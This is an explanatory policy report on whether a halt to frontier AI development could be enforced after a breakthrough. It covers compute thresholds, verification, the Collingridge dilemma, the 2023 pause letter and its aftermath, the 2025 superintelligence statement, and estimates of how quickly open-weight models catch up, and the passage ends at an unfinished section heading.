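# Whether a halt to frontier AI development can be enforced after a breakthrough, and the alternatives to a pause

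## What would a halt stop, and what does a breakthrough change?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies develop them, most of them in the United States and China. A halt is any stop to that development, whether temporary or indefinite, voluntary or ordered. A pause is a halt meant to end after a set time or once a stated condition is met. People have called for one or the other since the open letters of 2023. Whether a halt would hold depends partly on when it begins. A breakthrough is an advance that makes a new capability possible. It can leave behind a model, a known method or a file that anyone can copy, and an order to halt that would have worked a month earlier may then be much less effective.

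### How a frontier model is made

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names three main inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Algorithms are the methods for turning compute and data into a capable model, and as they improve, a given level of ability takes less compute. Data began as text and images from the internet and now includes much material that other models produce. All of this needs skilled people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of them matter for frontier work, within a range from a few thousand (the technical staff of the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer and chip-company employee).

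Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model enormous amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, using less compute and more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

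Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing power than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a cluster of only a few. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. So training is expensive and conspicuous, but its product is small and easy to copy. This gap has narrowed a little, because newer models do better with more computing time per problem, and the most demanding uses may need a large cluster too.

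Release is a separate decision. A company can keep a model for its own staff, sell online access without sharing the weights, or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). As long as the company holds the only copies of the weights, it can change the model or switch it off.

### What a halt could cover

"Stop frontier AI" could mean banning training runs above some size, capability research, the release of new models, or the use of existing ones.

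A limit on training is the easiest to write down. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The ceiling is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold, 10²⁵, which only triggers extra duties. Such thresholds don't cover what happens after training, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing ones attach no obligation to inference. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length.

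A ban on capability research would close another gap, since better algorithms let developers do more under the same ceiling, but it is much harder to define. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a laboratory's compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research, and an experiment on how a model reasons could plausibly count as either kind of research. Experiments can also be small. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that look good in small trials fail in large ones, so anyone trying to push the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to notice.

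A ban only on release would leave a company free to train a stronger model and use it internally. The draft treaty leaves existing models alone, so OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving theirs, and a halt would disrupt users less. This exemption assumes that nothing already built is too dangerous to run. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) observe in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that if a system that dangerous already exists, rules on training become much less relevant and control has to move to inference.

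Those three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation whose researchers argue for an international halt. The institute has produced much of the detailed thinking on how to run one, and its judgements about what is necessary deserve more scrutiny than its descriptions of the hardware.

### Who stops, and what enforcement takes

Companies could agree among themselves to stop, a government could order the companies on its territory to stop, or states could bind each other by treaty. A treaty would cover the most developers but is the hardest to get. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

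A voluntary stop can also become binding. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe how this might happen for a slowdown short of a halt. Industry would agree on a standard and then on a way to judge compliance, and government would then write the standard into law so that no company could defect.

Enforcing any halt involves making a rule, detecting breaches and responding to them. For example, someone with the authority to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to do so. Detecting a breach would then require knowing where the large clusters are and whether they are being used for training or inference. The response might be a fine or seizure if the offender is a domestic company, and sanctions or worse if it is a state. Succeeding at one task does not guarantee success at the next. If an inspector finds a breach at a foreign data centre,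 the finding changes nothing unless a government is willing to act on it.

### Four states after a breakthrough

Suppose the advance has already happened. What an order can still reach depends on what exists and who has it.

An order to halt has its best chance of working while one company holds the model and nobody outside knows of it. The government then only has to bind one set of managers and watch a known group of data centres. It could forbid release, further training and internal use, but it could not be sure that every copy of the model had been deleted. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a company that had erased everything might still be unable to prove it to another state. The government would therefore have to keep watching the company's chips and any route by which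 the weights could leave, though the weights may already have been stolen.

Once rivals know that a breakthrough is possible, they have less reason to fear wasting money on pursuing it, even if they have no idea how it works. A halt then has to cover every developer that could repeat the work, not just the original company, and covering those abroad requires diplomacy. Chip controls can still help enforce the halt, because a rival must run its own experiments and then its own large training run. If the original company sells access to its model, rivals may have a shortcut in distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation cannot by itself produce a more capable model than the one it copies, but it can spread abilities even when the weights stay private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A halt might therefore have to restrict access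 to the model as well.

When the method itself is known, no order can make researchers forget it, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Controls on compute still work as long as the method needs a large cluster. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under a 10²⁴ ceiling in about seven months to two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the ceiling and monitoring smaller clusters, or slow the research. Techniques for spreading one training run over many small sites would make enforcement harder.

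Public weights are the hardest case for a halt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. An order cannot retrieve the copies, but it can still stop the developer from training a successor, punish particular uses, and bind the cloud companies that host the model for others. Ansari finds that controls on such platforms can remain in place even when a user retrains the model to remove its built-in controls. If only a limited group has the weights, Barnett thinks authorities might stop them from spreading further, though it would be extremely difficult to confirm that they had.

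A breakthrough doesn't have to pass through these states in order. A company that publishes a model's weights but keeps the training recipe secret takes the model straight from private to public, and theft can give others the weights without any announcement. Researchers may also publish a method before anyone has used it to build a model with the new capability. A halt on large training runs could then still prevent that capability from existing.

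### When the breakthrough is AI that does AI research

An advance would upset this scheme if the new model could do the work of AI researchers and existed only inside the company that trained it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback loop that might follow, in which better models enlarge the effective research workforce and that workforce produces better models. Because the gains come through software, the loop can run on chips the company already has, and the company can use each improved model for research almost at once.

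Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on r, the returns to research effort. Each advance enlarges the workforce but also makes further advances harder to find. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress fades; at exactly 1 the pace holds steady; above 1 it accelerates. The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, from historical data in three subfields of AI, centre between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain. Experiments may need ever more compute, training runs can take three months or more regardless of the number of researchers, and some tasks may resist automation. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and partly indirect.

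A halt is difficult because running such a model can itself be capability research. An exemption for existing models would let the forbidden work continue, and a limit on new training runs would miss improvements from post-training or from better software around the model. Outsiders might not notice, since companies use their newest systems internally first. Governments could still restrict the computing, and Chan and colleagues suggest they develop options to pause specific AI research workloads in data centres. A few chips can run the model, but by Chan and colleagues' estimate, sustaining the equivalent of millions of top researchers would take the compute of a frontier developer. This helps enforcement, because a thief with a small cluster could run only a much smaller research effort. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive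 monitoring of people, though the systems are also easier to copy and hide.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can control a technology while it is young, but at that stage knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

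If the dilemma applies to frontier AI, a halt will be most enforceable when the case for it is weakest. A single order can stop work on a private model that has harmed nobody, but whoever gives it will look alarmist. After a disaster involving a model with public weights, an order would be far easier to justify but would have little effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench ineffective rules and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Barnett adds that nobody currently knows how to tell when a point of no return is near.

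Collingridge's prediction does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against about forty years of practice. Control worked better than he predicted when the risks came through familiar mechanisms such as known pollutants, when competent operators ran a few facilities with layers of precaution, as in nuclear power, and when the danger came from research that public funders could suspend. Frontier training partly resembles nuclear power, since skilled organisations run it at a few very large sites. But the article lists AI among the diffuse, loosely defined technologies that are hardest to manage, and a funding moratorium would do little to restrain companies that pay for their own research. Both descriptions seem right, because training is concentrated while the use of a released model is diffuse.

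Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the obstacles to control that Collingridge identified, including entrenchment, competition and scale, since large, capital-intensive systems with long lead times are expensive to correct. In AI, the money sunk in giant data centres gives their owners a reason to carry on, but the data centres also make training runs visible. Copying is harder to undo than entrenchment, because a determined government can overcome a lobby, though with difficulty, but cannot recall a file that has been copied. Barnett accordingly rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. The dilemma therefore probably understates the difficulty of control once weights are public, and overstates it while a capability still depends on large clusters.

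Collingridge's remedies for this problem included keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Barnett recommends measures of this kind. Before anyone has decided on a halt, governments would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor data centres.

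## What did the 2023 letters ask for, and what happened?

Little of that preparation existed in March 2023, when the first widely supported call for a halt appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March. It sold access to the model but kept the weights and training details private, so rivals knew what was possible but had neither the model nor instructions for building it. Only a few companies could have trained anything larger. These conditions were fairly favourable for requesting a halt, compared with those that might follow other breakthroughs.

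The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technologies that could threaten humanity's survival, made the request in an open letter dated 22 March 2023. More than 31,000 people have signed it. Fortune (2023) reported that the first signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

### The letter, clause by clause

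The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It allowed other AI research to continue.

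The letter called for a pause of at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would oversee, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter gave no clear rule for ending the pause, including whether training could resume after six months if the protocols were not ready. Three weeks later the institute described the pause as lasting until the protocols were in place. That might have meant years, because nobody in 2023 had a test that could establish the safety of a general-purpose model to that standard.

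The threshold was also hard to apply. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that most researchers regarded total training compute as a good proxy for a system's power and that a pause could cover runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so other companies had no official number to compare their plans with. Margaret Mitchell of the AI firm Hugging Face objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. A compute threshold might also have missed much of the progress to come. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared the age of giant models over that April.

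The letter called for a verifiable pause but named no inspector and did not list any records or data centres that companies would have to open. It did call for "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power, but governments were to set this up during the pause, so it would not have been in place when the pause began.

The letter did not list the companies or countries it meant by "all key actors". The institute later wrote of "a very small pool of actors", which was true at the time, so the omission mattered less than it would now. More seriously, the fallback clause did not specify which governments should act, under what law, or how long they should wait for the companies. The letter also stated no penalty for a company that broke the pause. For the three tasks of enforcement, it offered a rough rule and an intention to detect breaches, but did not say how to respond to them.

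A government that wanted to act on the letter would have had to write almost all of the rule itself. An open letter doesn't need the detail of a statute, though, and more precise terms might have put off some signatories. The institute also had precedents in mind, such as the restrictions on human cloning, in which societies had stopped first and settled the details later.

### What the policy paper added

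In April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) provided some of the missing detail. It made seven recommendations: outside audits, regulation of computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against model leaks, more money for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content.

The recommendation on computing power comes closest to a plan for detecting breaches. Governments would give developers access to large amounts of specialised compute only after a full risk assessment. They would monitor the use of compute in data centres on their territory, and chip firmware would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to know who their customers were. The institute pointed out that the United States already licensed exports of advanced chips, but only to certain destinations,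 so regulators could not learn about large domestic clusters from the licences. Chinese companies had also got around the licensing rules by renting computing power from cloud providers.

To deal with breaches, the paper proposed agencies with enforcement powers. It also proposed strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, who would have to pay for resulting harm even if they had not been careless. Both were rules for AI in general rather than penalties for breaking the pause, and liability does little against a company that trains a forbidden model but harms nobody.

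The institute conceded that its recommendations "may not be fully achievable within a six month window". It argued that a pause would at least hold "the moving target still" while governments began work on them. That is a reasonable argument for gaining time, but it means the companies would have had to begin the pause on trust.

### An indefinite shutdown, and a sentence without a pause

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about superhuman AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter. In a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and that a first failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

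He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

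Yudkowsky's article dealt with all three tasks of enforcement, which the letter had not. Its weakness is that it relies on people being nearly certain that superhuman AI means extinction, and so willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent may well find the strikes more dangerous, especially against a nuclear-armed state such as China. Yudkowsky later denied that he had proposed a nuclear first strike on countries that refused to sign, and said states should announce their intentions well in advance to avoid miscalculation. The threat of strikes deters only if governments believe in the danger strongly enough to carry them out, and in 2023 none had given any sign of such belief.

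The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach on 30 May with a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Center for AI Safety, 2023). Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the text short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* (2023).

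A pause was one of those specifics. The heads of leading laboratories were willing to sign a statement that committed them to nothing about the risk of extinction from AI. On the day of the statement, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified.

### The objections

The most hostile reply came from researchers behind the letter's first reference, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three days after the letter became public, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifted responsibility from the builders to the machines and drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting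 workers, taking data without permission, producing large amounts of synthetic media and concentrating power. The researchers wanted laws that forced companies to disclose training data and model designs and held them accountable for their products' outputs. They supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but a ban on training larger systems would not address harm from those already in use.

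Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, thought the danger was exaggerated for a different reason. They believed the technology was still far from human-level intelligence. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism". He favoured regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development. Ng argued that a pause was unworkable unless governments intervened, and that intervention would damage competition and innovation. He also thought six months would make little difference because he expected human-level AI to take decades. That forecast looks much weaker in 2026 than it did then. His point about governments has held up better, since the institute had itself proposed government intervention as a fallback.

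Others doubted that the right parties would stop. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) listed Bill Gates among the opponents. Gates said in an interview that a pause by one group would not solve the problem, and that he did not understand who was supposed to stop or whether every country would agree. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reported that Schmidt opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China". According to the South China Morning Post, he did want everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails.

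The Future of Life Institute's answer to Schmidt was that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system nobody could control. The first claim may have been right in 2023, but it would be harder to defend today, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. The second depends on the other side seeing the danger in the same way.

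A similar objection applied within the industry. Spinellis observed in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a limit at GPT-4's level would stop OpenAI from advancing while its competitors, some of them linked to signatories, could keep improving their models. Any limit set at the leader's current level has this effect. It might make followers more willing to join, but it gives the leader little reason to agree.

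Altman was milder than most of the critics. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. He complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said OpenAI was adding new abilities on top of GPT-4, which raised safety issues that the letter had left out. He was right that a rule about training does not cover them, but he did not propose a rule that would.

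### Why people signed

Many signatories shared the critics' doubts. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them from people they spoke with. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter warned of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway.

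They did agree that development was moving too fast. Some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be careful. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust each other to do the same. Others were addressing regulators or the public. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed expected a pause, but saw no other way to attract so much attention.

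The sample is small, covers only people who signed, and leans towards MIT because the researchers made a point of approaching early signatories there, so it cannot show what the other thirty thousand signatories thought. But it suggests that the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause. The letter succeeded in getting attention, but few people firmly believed in it as a plan for stopping development, even among the signatories who lent it authority.

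### What the developers did in the six months

The period ran until 22 September 2023. For OpenAI, the evidence is mostly Altman's own statements, which The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) collected. In April he denied that the company was training GPT-5. On 16 May he told a Senate hearing that it had no plans to start within six months, and in June he said GPT-5 was nowhere close to ready. Yet in February analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had concluded from Nvidia's chip sales that GPT-5's training was already under way. Outsiders had no way to check who was right, a problem that a verifiable pause was supposed to prevent.

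Other developers announced their releases publicly, so the dates are easier to establish.

| Developer | What it did, 22 March to 22 September 2023 | Would the pause have forbidden it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gave GPT-4 plugins for web access and other tools; denied training GPT-5 | Apparently not |
| Google | Released PaLM 2 and announced that a larger effort, Gemini, was in training (10 May) | Probably, in the case of Gemini |
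| Anthropic | Released Claude 2 (11 July) | Probably not, though the company did not disclose its compute |
| Meta | Released Llama 2 with downloadable weights (18 July) | No |
| Stability AI, whose head had signed | Released StableLM, a set of small open-weight models (19 April) | No |
| xAI, whose founder had signed | Musk announced the company (12 July) | No, since it had no model yet |

No leading developer announced a pause. Google continued developing Gemini, which it released in December, and outsiders estimate that the largest version used more training compute than GPT-4. Training it was the clearest probable breach of the letter's terms, though Google had never accepted them.

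Musk, who signed the letter, had registered an AI company in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and in April he talked on television about a rival to ChatGPT. Neither he nor Stability AI trained anything near GPT-4's level in those months, so both kept to the letter's wording. But they used the time to build competitors, as Spinellis had predicted, and a company in OpenAI's position could hardly have taken this as a sign of good faith.

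OpenAI may also have complied with the letter's wording. If Altman's account is accurate, OpenAI, the letter's main target, did not train a larger model for six months, but this had almost no effect. The company kept extending GPT-4, and AI companies did not produce the jointly audited safety protocols that were the purpose of the pause.

When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed some political effects: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to openness about its training data. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote that the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI development "don't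 even exist right now".

### Why there was no pause

The vague definition is the easiest explanation to rule out. It would have been a serious problem for any company trying to comply, but none tried. Uncertainty about whether Gemini would count as more powerful than GPT-4 was not the reason Google kept developing it. If companies or governments had wanted a numerical threshold, they could have agreed on a rough one within weeks.

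The lack of verification is a more plausible explanation for why the laboratories did not pause. The Future of Life Institute believed that they would themselves like a pause and kept going only because of competition. If so, a reliable way to check on rivals might have been enough. Kuipers's remark about trust supports this view, but the companies' behaviour mostly does not. A laboratory that feared only its rivals could have offered publicly to stop if they did. OpenAI could have made such an offer while giving up almost nothing, since by its own account it had no large training run to stop. Aguirre complained in September that the companies acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were unable or unwilling to say when or how it might happen.

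The call for a moratorium immediately failed because the institute had no authority to impose one and no government took up its request. Italy's data-protection authority, by contrast, could enforce existing privacy law. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The regulator gave the company until the end of April to comply, and OpenAI changed enough to restore the service before the deadline. The order affected only one product in one country and did not restrict training, but it got OpenAI to act within days, which tens of thousands of signatures had not done.

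No government used or sought such powers over training, probably because too few people agreed on the danger, and in particular on when it would arrive. By the end of May the heads of leading laboratories had publicly accepted that AI might cause extinction. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that all frontier developers pause certain work once tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent supported a pause in that event. But the testing group ARC Evals had examined versions of GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2 and found that none had such capabilities. Someone could therefore believe in the risk, support a pause in principle and still see no reason to begin one in March 2023.

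Supporters of the letter could reply that waiting for a bad test result means acting late, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. They may be right, but this argument did not persuade the people who could have ordered a pause. Definitions and verification may still be serious problems, because the 2023 attempt failed before either was tested.

### The 2025 statement and public opinion

On 22 October 2025 the institute made a new demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

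The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The statement calls for a ban on a capability that nobody has yet built, with no time limit but with stated conditions for lifting it. It does not restrict ordinary AI products, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The lack of a time limit answers the objection that six months is too short to achieve anything, and because the ban covers only a future capability, its supporters don't have to show that today's models are dangerous.

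Enforcement would be harder in one respect, because an inspector can measure the compute in a training run before it finishes but may learn only afterwards whether the result outperforms humans. Any law based on the statement would need a substitute that officials can measure in advance, most obviously a compute ceiling like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The conditions for lifting the ban have the same weakness as the old standard of reasonable doubt. The statement does not specify who decides that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

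The statement's supporters are politically much more varied than those of 2023. They include Bengio and Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter, and has since reached about 134,000. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's earlier letter. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies made a more limited request in a letter about being able to pace development. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

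The institute also claims the public's support. In a US poll that it released with the statement, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, summed this up by saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The published figures do not support that, because those who did not back unregulated development may want anything from mild safety rules to a complete ban, or may have no opinion.

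Other polls suggest that the public does want rules, and has for some time. In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited surveys in which Americans preferred a slowdown and 80 per cent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In a poll in the institute's newsletter two years later, nearly 70 per cent of US voters, and about the same share of Republicans, called oversight of these companies extremely or very important. Most voters would not notice any loss from oversight, but a halt might mean giving up better medical tools or a lead over China. Support for a halt could be quite different if the poll question mentioned those losses.

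## How fast does a breakthrough spread?

During the debate over the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up with the leading developers. An order that binds only those developers contains a new capability until someone the order doesn't cover also has it. By most estimates from 2026, that takes four to eight months.

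### How far behind the followers are

Most of the evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). All three take a recent model, find the older leading model it matches, and count the months between the two releases. The leading models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so the gap between closed and open models is largely also the gap between the United States and China.

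Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favours the open model, which only has to beat the older leader in 5 per cent of recalculations from resampled data. When the researchers required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The index also allows a rough cross-check. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average gap equals about seven months of progress.

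CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that it tested in April, was eight months behind the frontier. It used a statistical method from school testing that estimates an ability for each student (here, each AI model) and a difficulty for each question. The chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. DeepSeek's own results had put the model about two months behind. V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, such as a private one on rewriting programs in another programming language, where it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

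Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. The estimated lag also depends on the index. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as a US model from six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and matched GLM-5.2 with a model only 3.4 months older.

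Estimates of the lag are closer together for hacking, the ability that worries governments most now. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Six months is a reasonable central estimate for both general ability and hacking, give or take a few months.

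All of these estimates measure the time between public releases. Leading companies use new models internally before they release them, so a government that learned of a breakthrough on the day it happened would have somewhat more time than the estimates suggest. But followers have unreleased models too, which could offset some of that extra time.

### How a capability gets out

A rival may make the same breakthrough independently, especially if it was already working on the idea when the leader succeeded. This is more likely when more companies are near the frontier. In November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese developers had reached the frontier of open-weight models.

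Once a breakthrough is published, rivals no longer have to discover the method themselves. But papers often leave out the failed attempts, the choice of data and the engineering tricks that make a large training run succeed. People who change employers take that knowledge with them. A halt could encourage such moves, because engineers at a company that has stopped development would have a reason to look for work at one that has not.

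A follower can distill the leader's model without a paper or a recruit, by collecting the model's answers and training on them. This is cheap because the leader has already done the trial and error that produced good answers. But the follower can only copy what the leader's model will show to customers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was weak at attacking software. A plausible reason is that the US models on public sale have safeguards against requests for attacks, so there were few good examples to learn from.

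A breakthrough spreads fastest when others get the model's weights. When a developer publishes them, everyone has the capability on the same day. A thief gets it without having to train anything. The lag estimates cannot account for theft, because someone who has stolen a model has no reason to submit it for testing. Containment could therefore end well before any public benchmark shows it.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

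OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI kept the weights and training method secret, so rivals knew that the approach worked but had to reconstruct it. The full version, o1, followed in December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published the weights and an account of its training.

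R1, the first open-weight rival to OpenAI's o1, came out four months after the o1 preview. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A stricter comparison might add a few months, since an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142 on Epoch AI's index and o1 scores 143. Even so, an order to OpenAI in September 2024 would have contained the method for well under a year, and an order to withdraw it after January 2025 would have been pointless.

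Reasoning was an easy breakthrough to repeat, however. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a conventional model it had already trained. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the updated R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ in total, so the reasoning training added only about a fifth to the compute. A breakthrough that depended on a training run ten times larger than any before it would probably spread more slowly, because a follower would first have to acquire enough chips.

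### Who matched Mythos Preview, and when

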